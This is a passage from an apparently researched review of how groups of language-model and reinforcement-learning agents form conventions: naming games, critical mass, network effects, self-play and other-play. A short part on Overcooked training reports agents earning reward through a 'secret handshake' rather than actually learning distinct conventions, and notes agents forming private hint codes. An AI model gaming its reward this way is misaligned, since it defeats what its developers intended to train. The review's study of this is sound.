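| Llama 3 | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |

Claude's threshold is close to the one Centola and colleagues found with people, about a quarter. The other models' thresholds differ, so no single critical mass applies to language models. In Llama 3.1 groups, the convention of using Q collapsed without any committed agents, so it was never stable.

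Llama 2 is strange in the opposite way, because the group did not fully convert even with 15 committed agents. Each of the other nine would meet a committed agent in about two thirds of its encounters and would clearly earn more by switching. Most models had only 30 rounds, so some of the larger figures might fall with more time. The Llama 3 figures come from only three runs each and from agents that remembered three encounters instead of five, so they aren't strictly comparable with the rest.

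### Did the models already know the answer?

Language models learn from so much text that it probably includes research on coordination games. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argue that the agents may have recognised the game and reproduced its known outcome. *Data leakage* means that a model has already seen the material researchers test it on.

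Barrie and Törnberg gave the game's instructions to 14 models, ten times each, and asked whether the setup resembled a known theory in social science, what the best move was after a success, and how the game would converge globally. Most models recognised a coordination game and recommended repeating whatever had worked. They were less reliable on the third question, but many still predicted that play would settle on one action.

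Barrie and Törnberg also objected that the simulation's code makes agents discard their other words after a match, as in the original naming game, which would make agreement trivial. But the Llama 3.1 groups that abandoned Q are a good reason to doubt that this rule forced the models' choices. Every agent in those groups remembered only successful matches on Q, so if the code had removed M from their options, none of them could have picked it.

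In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Ashery and colleagues asked several models whether they were playing against one player or a whole population. Each model answered five times, and every answer was that the game had only two players. The models apparently took "globally" to mean "for both of us". GPT-4.1, for instance, predicted that the players would "lock in" to their first success. If all 24 agents did that, the group would never agree, because different pairs start with different letters.

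This is a good reply to the idea that the agents steered the group towards an outcome they remembered. It is weaker against the more modest objection that they may have learned from textbooks to repeat a success and to follow their partner after a failure. The rule would then be second-hand, but the group would still converge on a single letter through separate encounters, without any agent having planned or foreseen it. People also learn such rules. Barrie and Törnberg themselves cite research in which economics students were more likely than others to reach equilibrium in coordination games.

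Recall explains other observations less well. Nothing in game theory favours M over Q, and collective bias also appeared with random strings that are in no textbook. Committed minorities succeeded in changing the convention, so the models weren't following a fixed script of staying with the established letter, though they could have been following a remembered rule of copying recent partners. Llama 3.1 is again the hardest case for recall, because its groups dropped Q after unbroken success, whereas models, when asked, recommend keeping a successful choice. A quirk in how the model handles the two letters explains this switch well enough, so it need not be a social achievement.

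Researchers will find it harder to design experiments that models don't recognise. The September 2026 version of *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), an audit of 576 simulation studies, found that six models from 2026 correctly identified what a study was about in 65.2% of cases. A pilot with older models found 50.8%, but it covered only 39 papers, so the newer models may not account for the whole rise.

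Models can behave differently when they recognize an experiment. In one experiment that the auditors repeated, agents read a list of who was friends or enemies with whom and then adjusted their own relationships. The resulting patterns matched a well-known theory of friendship 61% of the time. This fell to 34% when agents had to work out the relationships from conversation. The auditors did not repeat the naming game, so it is unclear how much recognition affects its results.

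### Agreement from the first encounter

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, August 2026) compared 12 models with published human data. The models were small enough to run on one consumer graphics card and included several versions of Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral. In the naming game, 24 agents again chose from ten names and remembered five encounters. A convention counted as established once the agents' names had matched in 95% of the last 50 encounters.

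Ten of the models formed conventions. Six did so at encounter 50, the earliest the rule could detect one. Bin Tareaf kept the full record for five of those six. In all five, the agents matched on the first name in the list in each of the first 20 encounters. Every agent saw the names in the same order and picked the top one.

Agents that had never interacted with any others already used the same name, so they can't have learned it from each other. By Anagnou and Salge's tests, this agreement would be environmental scaffolding, because the agents would presumably pick the same name if they had no partners. It also differs from a focal point, because copies of one model can give the same answer without predicting the others' answers.

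Bin Tareaf at first concluded that these models did not negotiate at all, but withdrew this conclusion after giving each agent the list in its own random order. The five models then needed 75 to 129 encounters. Gemma 2, which had taken 130 with the fixed list, needed 250. Another model, Qwen2.5-7B, took 14 to 24 times as long as before and agreed in only two of three runs. Mismatches now occurred, and the agents had to resolve them through their encounters. Most groups still settled on the same name as before, because the models' shared preference determined which name the agents eventually agreed on.

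In Centola and Baronchelli's groups of 24 people, everyone used the same name by rounds 20 to 22. With 12 pairs in each round, that is 240 to 264 encounters. Most of the models were faster even with shuffled lists, but they chose from ten names while people could type anything, so the difference is weak evidence of how well either group coordinates.

Bin Tareaf instead compares the models with a simulation of the classical naming game that took 2,076 encounters, and concludes that the models were 2 to 28 times faster. That baseline looks too slow. Baronchelli and colleagues reported a run with 10,000 agents in which agreement took about 1.3 × *N*^(3/2) encounters, which would be only about 150 for 24 agents. On that estimate, the models with shuffled lists were not much faster than the naming game's simple rule.

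The benchmark also tested committed minorities of 10% to 40%. The human threshold lies between 21% and 25%. Bin Tareaf could estimate a threshold for seven models, of which two tipped at 20% and five at 30% or 40%. In two more models, no minority that he tested succeeded. The 20% results may not differ from the human ones, since 20% of 24 agents is not a whole number and each estimate is the smallest size tested that won at least half its runs. The other models seem harder to tip than people.

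Small changes to the prompt could determine whether a convention formed. Phi-3 formed one in 90% of runs when a sentence described the agent's character, and in none when the same description appeared as a table. Llama-3.1-8B normally formed none, but always formed one when the prompt described the agent as self-interested. Results from one model and one prompt are therefore weak evidence about language models in general.

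On the dispute over data leakage, Bin Tareaf found that a model's ability to name an experiment did not predict its behavior in that experiment. Barrie and Törnberg's questions show what models know, but a model can know that a game is a coordination game without that knowledge driving its choices.

### Who decided that matching matters?

Even if the agents recalled nothing, they had a reason to agree, because Ashery and colleagues told them to maximise points and gave them points for matching. Anagnou and Salge object that agreement then follows largely from the payoffs, as older models of convention predict. They accept that the shared letter passes their three tests, though it only weakly meets the requirement that similar groups reach different outcomes. But they complain that the experimenter supplied the *stake*, meaning whatever an agent acts as if it cares about. The study shows that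 language models can keep up a convention once they have a stake, but not which conventions they would form from stakes of their own.

Experiments with people also pay participants to match, but researchers know a lot about what people care about outside the laboratory. They know very little about what guides language models' choices outside experiments. Anagnou and Salge give the example of an agent that handles purchasing for a firm. It is instructed to "get a good deal" and also tries to be helpful to the supplier's agent. Nobody has put a number on either aim, so researchers can't use a payoff table to work out what customs many such agents would develop.

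Payoffs may not explain the agreement in the naming game. In one version of the game that Bin Tareaf ran, conventions formed even though agents earned more by mismatching. Bin Tareaf takes this as a sign that the finding is robust, but the small models could equally have been matching for a reason unrelated to the payoffs, such as a tendency to repeat what they had just read.

### What happens without payoffs?

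It is easy to remove payoffs from an experiment but hard to remove every other source of agreement. De Nobili and colleagues ran a naming game in which the prompt contained no points or description of a game. An agent saw its own list of words and a new word, *w*, and answered yes or no to "Do we add *w* to the list?" They report that groups of three small models always reached agreement, although Phi-3 groups at one setting had not done so after 175,000 encounters.

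Barrie and Törnberg's complaint about built-in rules does apply here. After each yes, the simulator deleted every other word from both agents' lists. If a model said yes to everything, each hearer would copy the speaker, and copying alone eventually produces agreement. The experiment shows how a model's errors speed up or slow down the process, but agreement did not require the models to favor a shared word.

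In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) left more of the outcome to the models. Their agents could settle on an arbitrary choice without outside influence, at least in groups below a certain size. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) repeated the measurement and also found that agents tend to adopt the majority opinion when they see their peers' opinions. This is better evidence that the tendency to agree comes from the models themselves. But the agents saw a list of other members' opinions, so each could respond to the group as a whole, which agents in the naming game cannot do.

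A model may conform because it takes the majority view as evidence of the right answer, or because it acts as if disagreement had social consequences. Anagnou and Salge describe a 2026 experiment by Bito and colleagues that separated these two causes. Each model voted in a simulated meeting on a question with no correct answer, after its peers had argued for the other side. Models conformed more when the ballot carried their name, when the vote would count in a performance review, or when they would keep working with the same colleagues. Five of the six models showed this kind of conformity.

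Anagnou and Salge call the result an *emulated stake*, a habit from training that makes a model act as though others' approval mattered to it. An emulated stake could support a norm, since other agents could reward or penalise it. It is not a norm on its own, because the colleagues in the meeting were only lines of text that the model could not affect.

Takata and colleagues placed agents based on GPT-4o in a simulated world that contained a bar. The prompt gave no payoffs and did not say that the agents wanted to go to the bar. The agents began to use shared hashtags, and some left the crowded bar, in the researchers' words, "for the collective good". The bar came from the El Farol problem, a famous puzzle about overcrowding, so the model may have recognised it. Shortening the name to "Bar" made no difference, but the model may still have recognised the puzzle from its structure.

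Agents can also have a stake set by the experimenter without seeing the payoff table. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025), agents harvest from a shared resource without being shown the table and must infer what harvesting and punishing lead to, but they still receive a payoff after each harvest.

Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post and reply to one another, comes closer to a setting where no experimenter sets the stakes. *MoltNet* (2026) found that most of its communities had recognisable patterns of posting, and that agents objected when posts broke them. Automated messages from one protocol had invaded some communities. Among the communities that discussed the protocol, 21 of the 30 invaded ones complained about it, as did 30 of the 60 others. *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026) found that posts with potentially risky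 instructions attracted more norm-enforcing replies than neutral posts did. However, *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (2026) cites a study by Li and colleagues which found that the agents' socialisation was often shallow compared with that of human communities.

These patterns may not have developed on Moltbook. Developers often train models to warn people about risky instructions, and agents with that training might post the same warnings even if they never read each other's replies. The complaints about the protocol are harder to explain by such training, but agents might have learned to complain about spam from human forums.

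Anagnou and Salge propose replaying the logs of a system of language model agents with the channels between agents cut, to see whether the pattern still appears. They would also compare prompts that let the agent decide what matters with prompts that state a payoff, and models before and after they are trained to follow instructions. In each test, they recommend measuring what agents do rather than what they say, since an agent may apologise for breaking a norm and then break it again.

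## How do group size, network and memory change what language models agree on?

Ashery and colleagues found collective bias in groups of AI agents. Most groups had 24 agents, any two agents in a group could meet, and each remembered up to five encounters. People who use AI agents may run many more of them, connect them differently and give them longer or shorter memories. Any of these choices can change whether the agents agree, what they agree on and how long it takes.

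### From two agents to ten thousand

Running a language model for every choice in a very large group would be too expensive, so Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, measured each model's choices once and reused the results. Their agents chose between two words and remembered up to five encounters. Either agent can say either word, so each encounter can go four ways, and an agent can have 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365 different memories. For each memory, the researchers recorded how likely the model was to choose each word. Simulated agents then drew their choices from these probabilities.

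They did this for four models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Phi-4 and Qwen QwQ) and eleven pairs of words linked to social stereotypes, such as "he" and "she". All agents in a group were copies of one model. Interaction affected the agents' first preferences in three ways:

- It could amplify a preference. Llama agents favoured "Mexican" over "American" on their first move, and their groups settled on "Mexican" even more often.
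- It could create one. GPT-4o agents were neutral between "White" and "African", but their groups settled on "African" more often.
- It could reverse one. Llama agents at first favoured "straight" over "gay", but groups of six or more usually settled on "gay".

Agents in the ordinary naming game can only amplify a preference because their bias doesn't depend on memory, but a language model's bias can change with what it remembers. All four models had nearly the same initial preference between "her" and "his", yet Qwen and Phi groups settled on "her" and GPT-4o and Llama groups on "his".

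Larger groups made more predictable choices. GPT-4o groups settled on "African" in 60% of runs with three agents, 72% with ten, 98% with 100 and all runs with 1,000. Above a threshold size, every group that agreed chose the same word. The threshold was two agents for Llama choosing between "short" and "tall", but about 10,000 for Qwen choosing between "Black" and "White". Large Llama groups often failed to agree when choosing between "old" and "young" or between "less" and "more".

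### Why chance matters less in larger groups

Suppose agents pick A or B with equal probability on their first move, but respond to their memories in a way that favours A. The group ends up with A unless more than 55% of the first choices happen to be B. B passes that threshold 27% of the time in a group of 24, less than once in a thousand times in a group of 1,000, and practically never in a group of 10,000. This is because random differences between agents largely cancel out in a large group, leaving the pull towards A.

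This requires some imbalance between the words. In the original naming game, neither word has an advantage, so the winner is random however large the group is. Qwen's high threshold for "Black" and "White" suggests that its responses to the two words were almost balanced.

A large group's convention could therefore have been different only in a limited sense. In 32 of the 44 combinations of model and word pair, either word is stable once a very large group uses it, according to figures in the 2025 preprint by Flint, Aiello and colleagues. A group that already used the losing word would usually keep it after a small disturbance, so the alternative that David Lewis required does exist. But large groups don't reach it when all their agents start with empty memories.

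Above the threshold, the agreement therefore fails Anagnou and Salge's multiple-equilibria test and counts as social scaffolding. This seems right if the model is part of the starting conditions. The winning word is still arbitrary in the sense that nothing about the task favours it and groups of a different model may choose the other word.

### Two kinds of error in one encounter

When De Nobili and colleagues ran groups of language models, the listener's yes or no decided whether both agents kept only the speaker's word. Unlike a listener in the original naming game, a language model can reject a word it knows or accept one it doesn't. Rejecting a known word misses a chance to shorten the agents' word lists, while accepting an unknown one makes the listener drop all its own words.

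The researchers varied the *temperature*, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, from 0.05 to 2. The time to agreement scales as a power of *N*, the number of agents. The last column of the table shows the exponent, which is 1.5 in the original naming game.

| Model | Rejects a known word | Adopts an unknown word | Average exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Almost never at the lowest temperature, 45% at the highest | About 50% early on at the highest temperature, then less often | 1.61 ± 0.28 |
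| Mistral 7B | Almost never, after the early encounters | At most about 15% early on, then almost never | 1.28 ± 0.13 |
| Phi-3 14B | 25% at the lowest temperature, 70% at the highest | Almost never, or 3–5% at the highest temperature | 1.59 ± 0.47 |

Llama groups took about four times as long to agree at the highest temperature as at the lowest, while temperature made no difference to Mistral groups. The results for Phi-3 are harder to interpret. Its 150-agent groups were slowest at the lowest temperature, even though they rejected known words least often at that setting. Agents in those groups had accumulated about 34 words each, compared with fewer than four at the highest temperature. But on average across all group sizes, Phi-3 groups tended to take longer at higher temperatures, with a large margin of error.

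The two errors can also be added to the equations for the two-word naming game. Let *r* be the rate at which listeners reject known words and *a* the rate at which they adopt unknown ones. With *s*, *e* and *b* as before (the shares who know only "shake", only "elbow" and both), the lead of "shake", *s* − *e*, changes at the rate

½*b*(2 − 3*r* − 2*a*)(*s* − *e*).

A lead therefore grows only if 3*r* + 2*a* is less than 2. If listeners never adopt a word wrongly, they can reject up to two thirds of the words they know before the lead starts to shrink. Phi-3 exceeded this limit at the highest temperature, but its groups still agreed. De Nobili and colleagues point out that the limit is sharp only for infinitely large groups. With 150 agents, chance can still produce agreement, while a much larger group might stay divided.

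The time to reach agreement grew with group size raised to an exponent roughly in line with the classical 1.5, at which tripling a group multiplies the time by 5.2. For Llama, the exponent rose from about 1.3 at low temperatures (about four times as long for a tripled group) to 2 at the highest (nine times as long). Some Phi-3 runs ended without agreement, so its true exponent may be higher. The groups had only 50 to 150 agents, and much larger ones would be needed to tell whether language models follow a different law.

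### Memory and neighbours

In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026) placed 16 agents running Gemini 2.0 Flash on eight networks in which each agent had three neighbours. The agents chose among ten letters, with the same payoffs as in Ashery and colleagues' experiment, and remembered their last two, five or ten encounters. Each of the 432 runs lasted 1,600 encounters, or 200 per agent on average. In 2,000 trials without memory, the model chose all ten letters about equally often.

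Four of the networks had short paths between agents and few tight clusters. The other four had tighter clusters or longer paths. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert call the first four "decentralized" and the other four "centralized". The table calls them "open" and "clustered" instead, because no agent was in charge in any of them. A run counted as settled once the number of letters in use stayed close to its final level, even if agents were still using several letters.

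| Network | Encounters remembered | Matches at the end | Encounters before settling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 2 | 99.6% | 419 |
| Open | 10 | 85.2% | 615 |
| Clustered | 2 | 94.2% | 926 |
| Clustered | 10 | 89.1% | 190 |

Agents with short memories in open networks came closest to a single convention. Agents with long memories in clustered networks quickly formed several local conventions and kept them. The other two combinations did neither well. Agents with long memories in open networks still failed to match in about one in seven encounters at the end, and agents with short memories in clustered networks took longest to settle.

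The agents mostly chose what their recent partners had chosen, which explains much of this pattern. In an open network, a long memory preserves choices that neighbours have since abandoned, as Barr suggested for his simulated agents. In a cluster, the same few partners keep repeating the same letter, so a long memory strengthens the local convention. In all eight networks, agents that linked different parts of the network matched less often than other agents, because their neighbours used different letters.

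A high rate of matching between pairs of agents can therefore hide disagreement in the group as a whole. In the clustered networks, about nine in ten encounters succeeded even though several conventions remained.

To see whether the results depended on Gemini, the researchers had two other models make 240 of the same decisions. Claude Haiku 4.5 matched Gemini's choice in 95% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini did in 94%. This is encouraging, but groups of those models might still behave differently, since small differences in single choices can add up to a different convention.

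### Larger networks and well-connected agents

Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, reused the stored choices of Flint and colleagues' four models to simulate networks of 1,000 to 100,000 agents. They compared four structures:

- a group in which any two agents could meet;
- a network with a few *hubs*, agents with far more contacts than the rest;
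- a more even network with about five contacts per agent;
- a network in which every agent had exactly four contacts.

GPT-4o, Phi-4 and Qwen groups agreed fastest when any agent could meet any other. The network with hubs was next, followed by the one with more evenly spread contacts and then the one where each agent had exactly four contacts. Having only four contacts made one Qwen group twelve times slower than a freely mixing one. With 16 contacts per agent, no Qwen group was more than 1.8 times slower, so agents don't need to meet everyone to agree quickly. Llama groups followed no consistent order.

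Lasting local agreements cause part of the delay. When Passaro and colleagues reshuffled the agents' contacts before each encounter, while keeping each agent's number of contacts the same, agreement typically came 14% sooner, and 45% sooner in the ten slowest cases. Clusters of neighbours also hindered agreement among the people in Centola and Baronchelli's experiment.

The network rarely changed which word won. In 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement, the same word won most runs on every network. One exception was GPT-4o's choice between "she" and "he". "She" won every run in freely mixing groups of 5,000 or more, but when each agent had four contacts, "he" won 71% of runs with 1,000 agents and all runs with 100,000. The reversal became more reliable as the group grew, so it was not due to luck.

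Fixed neighbours could even make agreement possible. Llama groups of 1,000 or more never settled on "young" or "old" when they mixed freely, but they always did in the more even network and in the one where each agent had exactly four contacts. They no longer agreed when the researchers reshuffled the contacts, so the agents needed to keep meeting the same partners.

Passaro and colleagues also tested what share of agents had to be committed to overturn an established word. In networks of 10,000 agents with hubs, the median share was 3% when the committed agents were the hubs, 16% when the researchers placed them at random and 35% when they were the agents with the fewest contacts.

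Hubs seem to have more influence mainly because they meet others more often. The best-connected 2.5% of agents had 55 contacts on average, compared with 8.6 for the whole network. If every connection is equally likely to be used next, these agents make up 2.5% × 55/8.6, or about 16%, of the participants in encounters. A random 16% of the group would make up the same share, and the least-connected 35% would make up roughly the same share. The critical mass may therefore depend less on how many agents are committed than on how often others meet them.

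These medians cover very different cases. The word that usually won was generally harder to displace than the other one. GPT-4o and Phi-4 groups were easier to overturn in sparse networks than when everyone could meet, but Llama's stronger words were harder to overturn in sparse networks.

### How far to trust the simulations

No experiment described here ran a live model for each agent in a group of thousands. Flint and colleagues' results for thousands of agents, and all of Passaro and colleagues' results, come from stored choices. The studies of memory and of errors in single encounters used live models, but their groups had at most 150 agents.

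Flint and colleagues checked the stored choices against live runs of the models for two word pairs in Phi-4 and one in Llama, with 20 or 50 runs for each group size, and found similar results. They also compared Phi-4's stored and actual choices for 64 possible memories. Four differed significantly, about as many as expected by chance.

In large groups, a slight error in the stored probabilities could still make the wrong word win every time if a model's responses to two words are almost balanced. Such errors are less likely to change the results for strongly favoured words. The simulated agents also could use only their last five encounters, whereas an agent in real use may have a long record of past work. In a smaller test, Flint and colleagues let agents give short reasons for their choices. Groups still developed a preference that their members had lacked, and it still grew stronger in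 larger groups.

### Groups of different models

All these groups consisted of copies of one model. *Who Is the Influencer?* (Minegishi, Feng and colleagues, 2026) mixed different models, usually with eight agents each from a large, a medium and a small model of the same family. Each model had its own meaningless five-letter label, and each of its agents started with 20 copies of that label in memory. At each step, one agent said a label and another added it to its memory. The prompt didn't mention a reward or a goal of agreement.

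In all seven model families, which included GPT-5 and Claude 5, the most capable model's label won most often. When two models competed, with twelve agents each, the stronger model's label won in 67% to 83% of runs. When three models of similar size from different families competed, their labels won in 39%, 36% and 25% of runs, too close to a third each to show a clear winner.

Minegishi and colleagues attribute this to how models respond to their memories. If 60% of a memory consists of one label, a model that copied what it had heard would say that label 60% of the time, but larger models say it more often. They therefore keep repeating their own label for longer, and other agents hear it more often. The researchers summarise this tendency as a weight, which in the Gemma 4 family was 3.44 for the largest model, 3.19 for the medium one and 2.52 for the smallest.

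In their equations, a label spreads if its share multiplied by its model's weight is above the group average. If only the largest and smallest Gemma models competed, the smallest model's label would need to make up more than 3.44/(3.44 + 2.52), or 58%, of what agents say to be expected to win. The same formula applies to two greetings with different payoffs. But the researchers estimated the weights from the same runs they wanted to explain, so the equations are more useful for describing the pattern than for testing its cause.

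Mixed groups could therefore settle on something we couldn't predict from any of the same-model experiments. A few copies of a strong model might also have disproportionate influence, as hubs do. Minegishi and colleagues let any two agents meet, so their results don't show whether a weaker model in a central position could outweigh a stronger one at the edge of the network.

### Groups of models and people

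In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) varied the share of language-model agents in groups that included people. In each of 40 rounds, random pairs described the same abstract shape and then saw each other's description. They measured agreement by how similar the final descriptions were in meaning.

| Share of AI agents | Agreement compared with people alone |
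|---|---|
| 12.5% | 8% higher |
| 33.3% | 23% lower |
| 50% | 15% lower |
| 75% | about 4% higher |

With few agents, the group mostly kept the people's way of describing the shape, using words such as "rabbit" and "sit". With 75% agents, it adopted the agents' way, using words such as "triangle" and "asymmetrical", and comparisons with animals or objects fell from 80% of descriptions to 5%. At proportions between these, neither side adapted enough for the group to agree. The improvement at 12.5% agents is the least certain result because only three agents took part in that condition.

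The agents' descriptions were similar to one another from the start and changed less than the people's did, so the agents acted a little like a committed minority, although nobody had told them to stick to a description. When Chen and colleagues told them to do so, agreement fell by a further 10%, but the agents had more influence on the ideas behind the final descriptions. A smaller model disrupted the group much less. When agents made up a third of the group, agreement was 0.53 with a 32-billion-parameter model and 0.73 with a 7-billion-parameter one, compared with 0.70 among people alone.

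*LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026) found a similar difficulty in pairs. Two people could form conventions, as could two models, but a person paired with a model shared fewer words with it, and they understood each other less accurately. People couldn't reliably tell when their partner was an AI, so distrust of machines is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Copies of one model may agree easily because they interpret things alike from the start, and they lose that advantage with a human partner.

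## How can an AI agent learn conventions it did not help to form?

Suppose a company trains a greeting robot by having it greet a copy of itself a million times. Both copies get a point whenever their greetings match, so they might settle on the elbow bump and match every time. The company then sends the robot to a town where everyone shakes hands. The robot keeps offering its elbow and earns no points, because its greeting never matches anyone else's.

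In *self-play*, an agent trains with copies of itself. This works very well for chess and Go, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2019) explain in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* that once self-play has fully worked out a strategy for such a game, that strategy is safe against any opponent. In a coordination game, a strategy learned this way works well only with partners who have reached the same convention.

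In a traffic game, ten agents moved around a grid, gaining 1 point for each destination they reached and losing 5 for hitting another agent. Across 20 training runs, some groups learned to drive on the left and others on the right. An agent that had driven well in its own group earned much less in a group that drove on the other side.

The loss can be far worse in a game with more to agree on. In the card game Hanabi, players work together for up to 25 points. They can see each other's cards but not their own, so they depend on hints. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) found in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* that self-play agents scored 23.97 on average with the partner they had trained with, but 2.52 with partners trained separately by the same method. One agent hinted at a certain colour to mean "discard the first card", but its new partner took the hint to mean "play the second".

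### Adding a few observations

Lerer and Peysakhovich's solution is to show the agent a few examples of what the group does. The agent still trains by self-play in a simulation, but it now tries to maximise

expected reward + λ × the sum of log π(*a* | *s*),

where π(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the agent would do what a member of the group did (*a*) in a recorded situation (*s*), and λ is the weight given to imitation. If the robot would offer a hand half the time where a local did so, that example adds log 0.5, or −0.69. If it would do so 99% of the time, the example adds only −0.01. The recordings therefore pull the robot towards the handshake while it is still learning.

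In the traffic game, 20 observations, two for each driver, were enough for agents to learn which side of the road to use. The agents learned how to drive through self-play, so they needed the observations only to learn this convention. Agents that only imitated the same 20 observations drove badly.

In a second test, a speaker had to tell a listener which of three landmarks to go to, using any of 20 symbols. There are 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 ways to give each landmark its own symbol, so pairs that had trained separately could not understand each other. Imitation alone was enough for a new speaker, but not for a new listener, which also had to learn to move around. Listeners that combined imitation with self-play did well after relatively few observations.

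The third test had a risky convention and a safe one, like hugging and nodding. Two agents could each collect plants worth 1 point, or earn 5 points each by reaching a stag together. Self-play did not lead to joint hunting in any run. After seeing recordings of agents that hunted, new agents often learned to hunt too, and they earned more than pairs trained by self-play alone. A few observations can therefore lead an agent to a good convention that it would rarely find through self-play.

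The method needs recordings from the right group, and it assumes the group has already settled on a convention. If the town later changes its greeting, the robot has to train again. Imitation can also create patterns that would not otherwise last. Suppose five agents each get a point for every other agent that makes the same choice. If one has to choose A, the other four can settle on B and stay there. Lerer and Peysakhovich suggest reducing λ during training to avoid this, although a constant λ caused no trouble in their experiments.

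### Avoiding choices that a stranger could not guess

Sometimes an agent has no recordings to learn from. Hu and colleagues imagine two strangers who each pull one of ten levers. If both pull the same lever, each gets 1 point for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. If they pull different levers, they get nothing. Agents trained by self-play learn to pull one of the nine, but a stranger has no way to tell which. Two strangers who each pick one of the nine at random match one time in nine, earning 0.11 on average. The tenth lever is a focal point because it is the only one with a unique payoff, so two agents that both recognize this can earn 0.9 without any shared culture.

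*Other-play* trains agents to make such choices. Before each practice game, the computer randomly relabels whatever can be relabelled without changing the game. An agent that always pulls lever 3 may find that its partner's "lever 3" is now lever 7. If *J* is the average score of two strategies and φ is a random relabelling, the agent looks for the strategy π that maximises the average of

*J*(π, φ(π)).

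Hanabi has five colours that can be swapped in this way. The table shows average scores with and without an extra training task, in which agents learned to predict whether their own cards were playable.

| Training method | With training partner | With separately trained partners |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play and card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
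| Other-play and card prediction | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Hu and colleagues then asked 20 members of a board game club to play with their best other-play agent and with a published self-play agent. People averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent, even though the self-play agent had averaged 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in the random numbers used in training.

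Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) note in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* that other-play needs a list of the possible relabellings, which is computationally hard to find. They instead trained a series of agents, each learning the best response to the one before it. Hu and colleagues had tried this earlier without success, but it produced competitive scores once all the agents trained at the same time. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) keeps other-play but uses learned symmetries, including some that are not simple relabellings.

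Even with the right list of symmetries, agents can develop private codes. One agent trained with other-play used a hint about any colour to mean "play the fifth card", a code that still works when the colours are swapped.

A more basic problem is that sometimes no option stands out. If all ten levers are worth 1 point, other-play can do no better than choose at random, which matches a partner's choice one time in ten. The two sides of the road are likewise interchangeable, so drivers need to settle on one arbitrarily. Other-play also ignores any choice a group has already made. When one lever is worth 0.9 points and the rest are worth 1, an other-play agent will pull the 0.9 lever, and it will score nothing in a town where everyone pulls lever 3. Other-play therefore suits meetings between strangers who have all trained this way, while an agent joining an established group needs to observe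 what the group does.

### Practising with incompatible partners

Developers can also prepare an agent for many conventions at once. Sarkar and colleagues (2023), in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, trained a series of agents, rewarding each for playing well with a copy of itself and badly with earlier agents in the series. This should push each new agent towards a different convention.

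However, an agent rewarded for playing badly with earlier agents can earn that reward without learning a different way to cook. In Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare meals together, the agent might put a plate in an odd place. A copy of the agent picks it up, but an earlier agent leaves it there. When the plate is left, the agent stops working and gets its reward, even if both would have cooked in the same way. This is a secret handshake, like the ear tug that let newcomers recognise each other in Robson's argument.

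To prevent this, the researchers began some practice games with a random mixture of moves from the agent's copy and an earlier agent, then let the copy take over. The agent can no longer tell from an untouched plate that its partner is a stranger, and if it stops working, it may lose points with its own copy. The researchers tested this in a small game where two players on a line of five positions tried to land on the same spot. Without mixed practice, a player stepped off the line and ruined the game in 16% of games between different conventions, but this never happened with a moderate amount of mixed practice. When there was too much, the "new" convention was identical to the old one in 24% of games.

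For Overcooked, Sarkar and colleagues trained eight conventions and then trained a final agent that could play with all of them. They tested this agent with 25 people.

| Partner | Average score |
|---|---|
| Agent trained by self-play | 2.08 |
| Agent trained on different conventions, without mixed practice | 2.48 |
| Agent trained on different conventions, with mixed practice | 3.68 |
| Expert human | 3.25 |

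The agent's knowledge of rare conventions probably explains only part of this success. Where the final agent could identify a convention, 20 of the 25 people mostly followed the one that ordinary self-play had found. But nobody followed a single convention throughout, so much of the benefit may have come from coping when people departed from their usual convention.

People may still use a convention that is not among the eight, and the final agent does not learn a partner's habits from earlier moves. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026) similarly criticizes methods for playing with strangers in general, because their fixed strategies do not let agents form new conventions during play. These methods also do not cover a common human solution, which is to agree on the conventions before starting.

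An agent that adapts during play has to allow for its partner adapting too. Suppose Ana offers a hand while Tom lifts an elbow. They will match next time if only Tom copies what the other just did, but if both copy, they will mismatch again and could keep swapping forever. *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) found that language-model agents coordinated worse when their depths of reasoning about each other did not fit together. The agent it proposes estimates how deeply its partner reasons and adjusts its own reasoning to fit.

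### Inferring rules from what people do

A newcomer could also treat a group's rules as something to find out from evidence. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, built agents that start with a list of possible rules and a low belief in each. The agents assume that everyone else knows the same rules and mostly follows them while pursuing their own interests. Each time they see someone act, they update their belief in each rule:

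new odds = old odds × (probability of the action if the rule exists) / (probability of the action if it does not).

Suppose a newcomer thinks there is a 5% chance that the rule "bump elbows here" exists, so the odds are 1 to 19. It expects people to bump elbows 90% of the time if the rule exists and 30% if it does not. Each bump it sees therefore multiplies the odds that the rule exists by three.

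| Elbow bumps seen in a row | Belief in the rule |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 1 | 14% |
| 2 | 32% |
| 3 | 59% |
| 4 | 81% |
| 5 | 93% |
| 6 | 97% |

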